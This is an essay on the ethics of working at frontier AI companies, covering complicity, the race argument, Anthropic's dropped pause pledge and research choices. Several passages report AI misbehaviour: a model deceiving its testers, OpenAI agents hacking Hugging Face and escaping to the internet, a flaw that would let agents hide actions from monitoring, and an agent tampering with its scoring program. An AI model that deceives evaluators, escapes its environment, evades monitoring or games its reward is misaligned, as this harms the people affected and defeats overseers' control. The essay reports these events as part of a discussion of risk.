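The payroll manager does work that every company needs and that is far removed from anything dangerous. She is a little like the Nazi postman in Lepora and Goodin's book, who delivered death sentences along with the ordinary mail, but nothing she handles is as incriminating. She has probably also thought less about how her work contributes, so she is less responsible.

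Shared purpose accounts for more than half of each person's blame, so the scores depend heavily on what that purpose is. If it's building the most powerful AI, the pretraining researcher shares it enthusiastically. If it's gambling with everyone's lives, perhaps none of them shares it, and their scores fall to 0.54, 0.18 and 0.01, though their ranking stays the same. The formula also oddly leaves badness out of its second half, so sharing a pickpocket's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's. The scale is more useful as a list of questions than as a way to calculate blame.

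Someone who scores low on the scale may still owe an explanation. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the scale to fertility doctors whose clinics promote expensive extra treatments with little evidence behind them. They call such a doctor blameworthy *pro tanto*, meaning as far as this one consideration goes. Whether she is blameworthy overall depends partly on how she responds, and a token gesture doesn't count. She might challenge the practice, reduce her own part in it, or at least explain openly why she stays while raising her concerns. On this view, the payroll manager who believes the project is dangerous should be able to say why she works there, though she owes a much shorter explanation than the pretraining researcher.

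### The problem of many hands

Imagine that an evaluator at an AI company finds that a new model sometimes deceives its testers, and reports this with the proper caveats. Her manager cuts the report to one line, a vice president sees that the other tests went well and recommends a release, and the chief executive trusts the recommendation. If the release ends badly, it may be hard to find anyone who did something terrible, a difficulty political theorists call the problem of many hands.

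It can also be hard to hold people legally responsible when each contributes only a little to a harm. *Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine* describes managers who each take a small step to keep information separate within a company, hoping to protect the company from legal trouble. Together, these steps make fraud more likely. But each manager believes that the other managers' steps have the real effect, so none believes that he is personally encouraging a crime, and none is liable under a legal test that depends on that belief.

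Kutz and Lawson would say that each manager is accountable for what they all did together. Ten people can each be seriously at fault for one disaster, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided among them. But blaming everyone equally is also dangerous. *Complicity at a distance* quotes Hannah Arendt's maxim "Where all are guilty, nobody is" and warns that declaring everyone guilty makes wrongdoing look inevitable and erases the difference between people's choices. In the AI example, the manager who shortened the report did something worse than the evaluator who wrote it.

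A company can prevent some of this by naming the person responsible for each judgment before a release. Employees can also stop relying on the next person in the chain to catch problems. For example, the evaluator could ask to see the summary of her findings before it reaches the vice president. This takes ten minutes, and she can do it without first settling how a group shares guilt.

### Is AI research like weapons research?

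The philosopher John Forge thinks that George should turn the job down, and that every other weapons designer should too. In *Designed to Kill*, he argues that weapons research is wrong because its primary purpose is to produce the means to harm people. He isn't a pacifist. He accepts that providing the means to harm needs a justification, and he examines the usual one, that weapons defend a country and deter its enemies.

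That justification may support keeping a weapon today, but *The Case Against Weapons Research* (Forge, 2014) argues that it can't support designing one. A design is knowledge that may outlast the war, the government and the alliance it was meant to serve, and the designer can't know who will use it or for what. Working only on defensive weapons doesn't avoid the problem, because Forge holds that no weapon is inherently defensive. According to Leveringhaus's review of his later book, Forge concludes that such work is neither permissible nor excusable.

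Forge's first premise applies to an AI system built to select targets, but not to AI in general. Most AI researchers are trying to make something useful, and their work can succeed without anyone causing a catastrophe.

Forge's argument about the future also applies to AI research, since a training method can spread to careless developers and a company's promises can lapse when its owners change. On its own, though, the argument would condemn far too much research, because metallurgists and microbiologists also produce knowledge that strangers may misuse in unpredictable ways. Forge can excuse them because they aren't designing the means to harm. To condemn AI research but not metallurgy, one needs a different premise. The obvious candidate is that AI researchers themselves expect a substantial chance of catastrophe, which would make them guilty of recklessness. Recklessness is usually less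 serious than intending harm, but hoping for the best is a weak defense for someone who knowingly takes a 10% risk with everyone's life.

It can be harder for AI makers than for weapons designers to shift responsibility onto others. After a massacre, a weapons designer can point to the soldiers who fired and the general who gave the order. But if an AI system escapes its makers' control and kills people, the makers may be unable to point to anyone who chose the killing.

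### Dirty hands

Lepora and Goodin's book begins with an encounter Lepora had in a war-torn country. After a medical talk, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when he raped women, and she said yes. She was left wondering whether her answer had made her complicit in his future rapes, according to *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a 2013 review of the book.

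Her answer may well have been right, since it could protect his victims from disease and pregnancy. But it would be strange if she felt she had simply given good medical advice. Philosophers use the phrase "dirty hands" for acts that are justified overall but still leave the person who did them with a moral debt. The political philosopher Michael Walzer made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of a politician who orders the torture of a prisoner to find hidden bombs. Walzer thinks the politician may be right to give the order but is still guilty of a wrong.

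A utilitarian finds this confused, because an act with the best available results leaves nothing to feel guilty about. Lepora and Goodin disagree. Reagle quotes their view that it's better to recognize a lesser evil as an evil than to claim that pure intentions make it innocent. For example, an AI company may impose a risk on a nurse in Peru. Even if a researcher at the company is right that her work lowers the overall danger, and the nurse benefits, the nurse may still have a complaint about how the researcher and her colleagues went about it.

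Having dirty hands is different from having bad luck. Williams describes a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and rightly feels terrible about it. Unlike the driver, the politician and the researcher chose what happened.

People usually make amends for a harm after it happens. An airman who bombed Dresden could later remember it, confess to his part and support peace with Germany. After human extinction, nobody would be left to make amends or receive them, so a researcher who thinks she has dirty hands has to start while things are still going well. She could tell people outside the company honestly how large she thinks the danger is, support rules that would cost her employer money, and keep checking whether her justification still holds. If she does none of this, feeling guilty does little good, and it may even make it easier for her to stay by convincing her that she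 is a person of conscience.

### Justifications, excuses and stigma

People defend themselves against blame in two main ways. They can justify what they did by saying that it was right in the circumstances, or they can offer an excuse, admitting that it was wrong but saying that they aren't fully to blame. For a researcher, "My work makes a catastrophe less likely" is a justification, and "I would lose my visa and have to leave the country within weeks" is an excuse.

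Someone with a good justification can carry on and advise others to do the same, but someone with only an excuse should stop as soon as the pressure eases. The employee with the visa problem therefore has a reason to look for another sponsor. Ignorance is the most common excuse for taking part in a harmful project, but a researcher who already puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can't claim it. She could still be excused for an honest mistake about whether her own work raises or lowers that chance, if she has looked into it carefully.

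Critics of the AI industry disagree about how harshly to blame its staff. In June 2025, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a forum post urging people to say loudly and often what they believe about AI. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that courage should extend to moral judgment. He wanted people to stigmatize everyone who works in the industry, including safety staff at the leading companies, whom he accused of making their employers look respectable. He said they could redeem themselves, after a period of shame, by exposing what they had seen.

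A capabilities researcher at Anthropic objected that working for an AI company requires less of a moral failure than working for a tobacco company, even though it could do far more damage. He argued that most AI staff don't believe they are doing harm, so one can't judge their character by the worst possible outcome. He thought his own work reduced the danger on balance, but estimated about a 25% chance that it was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake. When another participant replied that people remain responsible for harm they didn't foresee, he agreed that it was reasonable to accuse staff at the major companies of negligence or willful ignorance.

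Miller thought the comparison with tobacco was special pleading. He answered that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill 8 billion. He thought AI workers looked better only because nobody had yet stigmatized their industry. He also argued that they couldn't claim ignorance, because they were clever and their own chief executives had acknowledged the danger. He credited stigma with helping to end slavery and restrict landmines and chemical weapons. He doubted that police or soldiers would enforce a ban on superintelligence unless they thought building it was wrong.

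Miller is right about the scale of the danger. The expected deaths from a 10% chance of extinction equal about a century of deaths from tobacco. But a cigarette company's staff know that their product kills people who use it as intended, and they can't claim that making more of it saves lives, as some AI staff can about their own work. That claim may be false, but a critic has to answer it before treating those AI staff like people who sell cigarettes.

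Other participants objected to the tactic more than to the judgment. One said it's fair to call someone's work evil, but that calling the person evil ends the conversation and makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually. Another thought that militant vegans had put people off by calling them murderers, and noted that campaigns against weapons and tobacco had mostly targeted companies and leaders and had rarely tried to shame researchers. An alignment researcher at OpenAI who lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust said that comparisons with Nazis did not make him want to talk to the people making them. Miller answered that a decade of polite conversation had failed to slow anything down.

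Nobody in the exchange had good evidence about what stigma would do to AI companies. It might deter talented graduates from applying, but it might also drive out the employees who care most about what others think of their work and leave the companies with those who care less.

In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport makes a similar charge against the companies themselves. If they truly believe their products could lead to human extinction, he writes, the only morally valid response is to stop at once and do everything possible to make the other developers stop too. This overlooks the possibility that a company lowers the risk by continuing. Newport's choice of target is easier to defend than Miller's, though, because executives set the company's course, while most staff can only decide whether to help.

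Complicity comes in degrees, which gives critics a reason to be more selective than Miller. A pretraining researcher deserves plain criticism from her friends if she estimates a 20% chance of extinction, could easily work elsewhere and has never asked whether her employer makes things worse. Shunning the company's payroll manager would punish somebody who could do almost nothing about the risk.

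## Can working inside a frontier AI company be justified by making AI safer?

Newport's demand that worried AI companies stop at once would be hard to reject if stopping were sure to make everyone safer. The usual reply is the race argument, that a careful developer should build dangerous AI because otherwise a less careful one will. Many worried researchers rely on some form of it. If it's sound, it also rebuts much of the charge of complicity, because a company that lowers the overall danger may not be committing the wrong its staff are accused of contributing to.

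### The race argument, premise by premise

The argument has three premises: somebody will build AI capable of causing a catastrophe whatever this company does, the company is more careful than its rivals, and being at the frontier lets it put that care to use. If these are true, the world is safer with the company than without it, as long as the good it does outweighs any harm from speeding up the race.

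People disagree about how a careful company would make the world safer, and each version of the argument depends most on a different premise.

| Version | How it is supposed to reduce the danger | Premise it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Getting there first | The company builds the most dangerous systems before reckless rivals do, and handles them better | It is more careful than its rivals and will stay so under pressure |
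| Influence | Its example, evidence and lobbying make rivals and governments more careful | It needs to be at the frontier to have this influence, and will use it for safety |
| Access | Its staff can study the strongest models | Important safety research can't be done from outside |
| One employee | A researcher reduces the danger even if the company adds to it | Her own work does more good than the help she gives the company |

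Every version of this justification assumes that others will build frontier AI anyway, which is less certain than it sounds. Governments could forbid the largest training runs, and each company's progress gives its rivals a reason to hurry. In an online exchange about Anthropic, one critic compared developers who call the race inevitable to a general who calls war inevitable and so never takes responsibility for starting it.

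A company's effect on the race can also outweigh a large advantage in safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company has a 25% chance of building superintelligence first, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it does and 20% if a rival does. The overall risk is then 17.5%. But suppose the rivals would have taken a year longer without this company to compete with, and that the extra year of safety research would have cut their risk to 16%. The company has then raised the risk by 1.5 points, although it is twice as safe as its rivals. If its example also led the rivals to cut their risk from 20% to 18%, the overall risk would be 16% and the company would have made no difference. If they cut it to 16%, the overall risk would be 14.5%. So a company that probably won't come first may do more good by making its rivals safer than by beating them.

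The critic in that exchange would reject the argument even if every premise were true. The critic argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself in a way slightly less likely to work. By the same reasoning, you may not build a doomsday machine just because others are building one. The other participant replied that a company like Anthropic can't bring the risk to zero by stopping, and compared stopping alone to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

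Neither comparison fits well. A murderer wants his victim dead, whereas the company hopes that nobody dies. But a country's nuclear weapons can deter its enemies from using theirs, while one company's superintelligence may do nothing to stop a rival's from escaping. Defending the company requires evidence that its work makes a catastrophe less likely overall, and its rivals' recklessness isn't enough to show that.

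### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, who puts the probability of catastrophe in the double digits, accepts nearly all of the critics' points but still took a job at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he writes that Anthropic could cause a catastrophe or play an important part in one, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

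He also does not believe that anybody has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which he summarizes as getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem for us.

Carlsmith doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of AI currently justify the danger. He suggests in a footnote that even a selfish person would probably do better to delay superintelligence for at least a few years. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else may build it instead, but adds that people can misuse this reasoning, for instance when they mostly want to be involved.

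This would imply that all the developers should stop together, and he agrees. He supports capability restraint, meaning slowing or halting the development of more powerful AI, by agreement or by law, until people understand far better how to make it safe. But he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should stop alone.

One argument that Anthropic should stop racing to build AI comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Some philosophers think that two people who reason alike should cooperate, because each can expect the other to reach the same decision. If the AI race works like this, Anthropic should stop, since developers who reason as it does would stop too. Carlsmith answers that some developers say they will continue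 whatever anyone else does, so their choices are not linked to Anthropic's in this way.

His answer is only as reliable as those developers' statements. A company in a race has an obvious reason to say it will never stop, because it wants its rivals to give up. Some of these developers might behave differently if others actually offered to stop.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it, but notes that one would also have to imagine what its staff would be doing instead. Whether the company does good overall is not "a decisive crux" for him, provided his own work there does good.

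He explains why in another footnote. The main consequentialist reason not to join a harmful institution is that a new employee usually strengthens whatever it is already doing. If a company makes a catastrophe more likely, then by default so does each person it hires. But some jobs reduce the risk. In the earlier example, a company with 5,000 staff adds 1 percentage point to the risk, so the average employee adds two in a million. A safety researcher there might add one in a million by improving the company's products and remove three in a million by finding faults in its models. Her work would then reduce the risk by two in a million, even though the company as a whole increases it.

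For a consequentialist that could be enough, but Carlsmith recognizes that some duty might still forbid the job. He also mentions a complication from decision theory, that a person may have to choose a policy for everyone who reasons as she does. One safety researcher might improve a company's tests by joining, but if a thousand people join for the same reason, they may leave regulators and independent evaluators short of staff and make the company look safer than it is. She would then need to ask whether it would be good for all of them to join.

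Carlsmith relies on intuition rather than working through these objections. He has a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic, are right to do safety work at AI companies. If the intuition is reliable, it isn't always wrong to work for an institution that does more harm than good. The argument is valid, but the intuition may be biased, since people tend to think well of what their friends do. The conclusion is also modest, because even if some people can justifiably work at such a company, a particular applicant might not be one of them.

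Carlsmith's job, helping to design the document that describes how Claude should behave, isn't an obvious way to reduce the main danger. He takes seriously the objection that most of the risk comes from AIs that would disobey any such document. He answers that an AI could also do terrible harm by obeying badly written instructions, and that he is unusually well suited to the work.

One commenter said that Carlsmith's essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and wanted him to campaign for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the same considerations differently. The first commenter was right to ask about alternatives. Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chooses not to explain his thinking on that, so readers who want to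 follow his example have to make the comparison themselves.

### The 80,000 Hours rule and its exceptions

Carlsmith writes mainly about one job, while 80,000 Hours tries to advise anyone considering working at a frontier AI company. In September 2026 its recommendation was still "it's complicated."

80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is to avoid work if one of its main effects is to speed up progress toward transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole world, before anyone knows how to build it safely. The rule excludes the great majority of jobs at frontier AI companies. Engineers who make the models larger speed up progress directly, and people in sales, marketing, fundraising or human resources do it by helping the company succeed. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid all these jobs unless they "feel awesome" about the company being a force for good.

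The exceptions are jobs aimed at reducing the danger, such as safety research, information security and writing the rules for releasing models. People in these jobs may reduce the risk even if the company increases it. They also have stronger models, more computing power and closer contact with the people building them than outsiders have. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting a powerful model from theft is useful however irresponsible the company is, but that working in its communications department is not.

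It also allows that speed isn't always bad. If developers slow down now while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, they may later advance in a sudden leap, leaving less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous. An unusually responsible company that moves quickly might also keep less careful projects out of the field. As 80,000 Hours points out, this second reason applies only for readers who think such a company exists.

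Some people want to do capabilities research for a few years to learn skills they will later use for safety. One expert quoted by 80,000 Hours defends this by noting that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, so one more person would add only about a six-thousandth to the field's work. The charity doesn't rule out such reasoning, although it is wary because people can use it to justify unethical acts. But if the whole field's work raised the risk of extinction by just 1 percentage point, a six-thousandth of that would still be about 13,000 expected deaths.

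The review has two limits. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. Most of the review's comparison of the companies dates from 2024, so it credits Anthropic's safety policy with prompting similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind without considering how Anthropic later weakened its own.

### The case against going inside

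The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* says the answer is always "No" when people ask whether to work at a frontier AI company. It argues that these companies mainly produce research that hastens superhuman machines, and that none is on track to make such machines safe. 80,000 Hours gives ordinary software engineers similar advice. The disagreement is about safety jobs, and critics have several reasons for thinking that even those do more harm than they seem to.

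A respected safety researcher who joins a company makes it look more trustworthy. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by explaining in an essay how far he endorses Anthropic. He feels better about it than about some of its competitors, but he thinks he is much more worried than its typical employee about AI escaping human control, and he might push harder for regulation. Unfortunately, far more people will learn that he works there than will read the essay.

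Employees may also change their minds for bad reasons. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against these jobs because colleagues can change a person's views without giving her good arguments. Carlsmith won't promise in advance to resist his new colleagues' arguments, since they might be right. That's reasonable, but he will find it hard to tell whether he was persuaded by their arguments or gave in to constant pressure. Employees may also end up doing different work than they intended. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that encouraged applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles.

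Another worry is that Anthropic employs too many of the people who care most about safety. They may start to think alike, hesitate to criticize the company and all suffer if the company goes wrong. Carlsmith accepts that he is adding to this concentration. A researcher who would be the two-hundredth safety specialist at a company might be the fifth at a government institute, where one more person could make a much bigger difference.

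### Can staff trust the company's promises?

Versions of the race argument that rely on a company's care or influence assume that it will behave well even when doing so hurts its business. Critics of Anthropic have listed many reasons to doubt this. At least two early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, left conversations with its chief executive believing that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. It later released models that did. Some employees have said that avoiding this had been a general aim rather than an explicit commitment.

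Carlsmith thinks it would be bad if Anthropic made such a promise and broke it, but he notes that the company had taken costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier. He thinks breaking a promise is different from profiting from a sincere reluctance that didn't last. That distinction is fair, but the sincerity did not help any investor or employee who relied on the reluctance. Carlsmith also criticizes Anthropic for its past use of secret non-disparagement agreements with departing staff, which it has since dropped.

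A critic also accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken or kill SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, while telling the public it wanted regulation. Anthropic argued that safety practices were too immature for the state to prescribe, and that the law should instead hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. This was an odd position for a company whose staff fear human extinction, after which nobody could enforce a penalty. The critic relies partly on unnamed sources, and says the other AI companies behaved much worse.

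OpenAI's record gives its staff similar reasons for doubt. According to 80,000 Hours, the company used financial pressure until May 2024 to make departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements. It had also publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, and several senior members left amid reports that the team never got it. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

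The clearest test came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy had originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when its safety procedures fell behind.

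The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It still commits to certain standards when it can be confident that its competitors are meeting them too. It also promises public safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, though it says the goals are not hard commitments. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to approve the outside reviewers of these reports.

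Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the policy change for about a year, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years the company would build models that the old policy would have required it to protect from government-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

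Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company would probably be a mistake, because there can be a long period in which nobody can show whether a model is safe or dangerous. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models were unlikely to help people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that outsiders would think a company that paused in such a period was raising a false alarm.

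The critic who discussed Bob's murder predicts the opposite. The critic argues that people everywhere, including employees of rival companies, would take the danger more seriously if a company gave up a business worth billions because it didn't want to cause human extinction. No frontier AI company has shut down for this reason, so both predictions are guesses. Karnofsky accepts that a pause by one company might someday be the best way to alert people to the danger.

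Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision, including when competitors made no similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily think it bound the company to stop, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. One outsider says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Those employees may have been sincere, but they were wrong about what would constrain their employer.

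A researcher who joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop if it couldn't make its models safe has lost her reason for being there, though one who joined to study powerful models still has hers. But it matters to both that the company cited its competitors' behavior to justify loosening its own rules. The race argument can be used to justify this indefinitely, since a developer can nearly always find a less careful rival. An employee who accepts the argument therefore needs a limit of her own that doesn't depend on what rivals do.

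### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By August 18, OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources toward safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic also paused part of its training after the hack.

In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, barred internet access and resumed training on October 1. It also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

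METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, reported on October 22 that they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

These pauses show that a company can stop for some weeks and remain in the race, so an executive who says that competition never allows a pause is exaggerating. But they provide little evidence about a pause of several years, which is what worried Karnofsky. They also came after something had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic's old pledge would have required it to stop beforehand. If the first serious failure could be the catastrophe itself, a company that stops only after failures isn't careful enough.

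### What can staff take credit for?

Staff inside the companies have probably made some progress on safety. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models are harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would have been without a policy like the old one. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky is a senior insider with reason to think well of such efforts, but he isn't sure the goal was worth all the effort it took, and he thinks the policy may have led the company to neglect more ordinary security.

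The policy also spread to other companies. GovAI counts 11 that have since adopted similar frameworks, and says these helped provide a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is the best evidence for the influence version of the race argument. It is much weaker evidence that the people who wrote the policy needed to work at a frontier company, because Karnofsky developed the basic idea in 2023 with METR, which is not an AI developer.

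Employees have sometimes changed their companies' political activities. The critic who accuses Anthropic of undermining SB 1047 also says that it reduced its opposition after staff pushed back, an admission that is more believable coming from a critic. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells frontier staff that they have rare influence that may soon disappear, and says that OpenAI employees' objections to the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments. Its other two examples from OpenAI are less helpful to someone deciding whether to stay, because both concern what people did after leaving. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote a widely read forecast.

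There is not enough evidence to credit safety staff with the 2026 pauses. They may have argued for stopping, and may have had the plans ready, but an attack on another company, followed by a second escape, gave OpenAI's executives strong reasons to stop regardless of what safety staff said. Staff may also deserve credit for preventing accidents, which would leave no public record.

Employees can use their influence to weaken a safeguard as well as strengthen one. Karnofsky joined Anthropic because he cared about reducing the danger, and he led the effort to remove its pledge to pause. He may have been right to do so, but an applicant who hopes to influence a company may find that equally worried colleagues push for the opposite of what she wants.

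### When defenders say they would leave

People who defend working inside these companies also describe conditions under which they would leave. Neel Nanda would leave if he stopped believing that his work directly reduced the risk. Carlsmith says that if he concludes working at Anthropic is a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. He would also see it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing in public roughly as much and as freely as he wants. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there.

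80,000 Hours sets conditions that an employee can check more easily. She should understand the risks well, be able to resist social pressure, and avoid any financial or psychological situation that would make leaving very hard. She should keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company's success. She should also notice if her job changes and no longer has the effect she took it for. A researcher who was hired to test models for deception but now spends most of her week making them more useful to customers has failed this condition, even if her title still includes "safety."

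Most of these conditions concern the employee, but a defense based on the company's carefulness also needs a condition about the company. Carlsmith is wary of any argument for joining Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race alone and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He doesn't say in the essay what would show that this time had come. An employee who is counting on her company to stop should try to write down what those signs would be before she starts, and how long she would wait for the company to act.

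## Which research should a worried researcher decline or withhold?

A researcher who has chosen a good employer still has to decide which projects to work on. One member of a safety team might spend a year finding out when models deceive their testers, while a colleague makes the same models more agreeable to customers. Academics and students who never work for a frontier AI company also have to choose their projects.

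Someone who thinks more powerful AI could cause a catastrophe has an obvious reason to turn down a project that mainly makes AI more powerful. It's harder to know what to do about safety research that also makes AI more useful, and therefore more profitable. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers.

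### How a safety method helped to sell chatbots

After pretraining, a model continues whatever text a user types. If the user types a question, it may add more questions, because the internet is full of lists of questions. RLHF lets developers correct this without writing down what makes an answer helpful or polite. They have the model write several answers to each request and pay people to choose the best. They then train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second.

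Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 to make AI safer. He hoped to develop methods for AI systems to help people check work too complicated to judge alone, and these methods need something like RLHF to build on. But people will also pay for a model that does what they want. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch.

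In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended that research against people who thought it had hastened dangerous AI. He argued that RLHF did little for companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He also thought that keeping models clumsy would lead people to underestimate them, making later progress more abrupt.

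One critic replied that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for AI research as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano guessed that dangerous AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic thought the delay would have been closer to 8 to 16 weeks, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. Christiano later guessed that all his work at OpenAI, including some early training of language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

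In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened its users. The critic took this as evidence that a company can't sell a chatbot without RLHF, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft hadn't used it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. Bringing dangerous AI forward by three days then adds 0.008 points to the risk, or about 660,000 expected deaths, while bringing it forward by eight weeks adds 0.15 points, or about 12 million. RLHF would have to cut the risk by about 19 times as much to make up for the critic's eight weeks as for three days. Christiano would object to counting every week equally. Few people were working on the danger in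 2018, and he expects most useful safety research to happen when researchers can study systems close to being dangerous, so losing a week early does less harm than losing one late.

Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that in most of science, the main effect anyone has is to make things happen sooner. He had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, which gave safety researchers an early start on the next problem. That's a good defense as long as companies don't get the same early start, but some of his own team began applying the results to OpenAI's products. The early start was also less useful than he had hoped. He concedes that most follow-up methods didn't work well on the models of the time, and that he had underestimated the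 model size they needed by a factor of about 100.

Companies now use RLHF routinely and have strong commercial reasons to keep improving it. Researchers have documented serious flaws in it, such as a tendency to reward answers that merely look right to the person rating them. A safety researcher today therefore has a much weaker case for making small improvements to RLHF than Christiano had for working on it in 2017, but a stronger case for studying how it will fail on more capable systems.

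### What to ask about a project

In the same discussion, a commenter imagines Alice, who trains an AI agent that learns to tamper with the program that scores it. She adds a check that penalizes the agent whenever it comes close to being able to tamper, and the tampering stops. Bob tells her that a more capable agent could learn how to tamper through innocent-looking exploration, which her check would miss. If Bob is right, Alice has made today's agents more reliable and easier to sell without making the systems she fears any safer.

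Alice should have asked what her project would speed up besides safety. Measuring when such checks fail might have been a better project, because it would have taught developers about the danger without making their product much better.

She should also ask who will be able to use the result. Halving the cost of training a model will help every developer, especially those who couldn't previously afford to compete. If she finds a better way to stop thieves from copying one company's models, it's fine if the method is never used outside that company, as may happen.

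Finally, she should ask whether the safety gain would come without her work. If customers are already complaining about a fault, a product team will probably fix it within months. A safety researcher should usually leave such faults to the product team and work on problems that customers won't notice until it's too late.

Students have the most freedom before they choose a supervisor, so that is the time to ask these questions. A doctoral student who becomes worried two years into a project could offer to study how the method fails, which would let her keep most of her code. Professors can change topics more cheaply than their students can, and they often choose topics for students who don't feel able to refuse. (An undergraduate's class project that nobody will ever build on isn't worth agonizing over.)

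### Advancing protection first

Bostrom has long argued for differential technological development, the policy of advancing protective technologies before dangerous ones. It suits people who doubt that anyone can stop a technology forever, because the order in which technologies arrive can still matter. For example, it's better to have a vaccine before somebody makes the virus.

Suppose AI capable of causing a catastrophe is ten years away, and a reliable way of controlling it is twelve years away. The world would then spend two years in great danger. A project that brings the control method forward by six months and the dangerous AI forward by one month shortens this period by five months, so it's worth doing. A project that brings both forward by six months leaves the period at two years and does some harm, because governments would have six months less to agree on rules.

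The policy is difficult to apply when people can't tell which technologies are protective. Christiano thought RLHF was protective, his critics thought it was dangerous, and they still disagreed after seeing some of the results in ChatGPT. A researcher can also talk herself into calling almost anything protective, so she should ask a skeptical colleague to estimate how many months the work would advance safety and how many months it would bring the danger forward, before sharing her own estimates.

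### Whether to publish

A researcher who has already done the work still has to decide what to tell people about it. Publishing lets others find her mistakes, and a safety method helps nobody if the companies that need it never hear of it. Secrecy also gives more power to whoever already knows the secret. But nobody can take back a published method, and careless developers can read it too.

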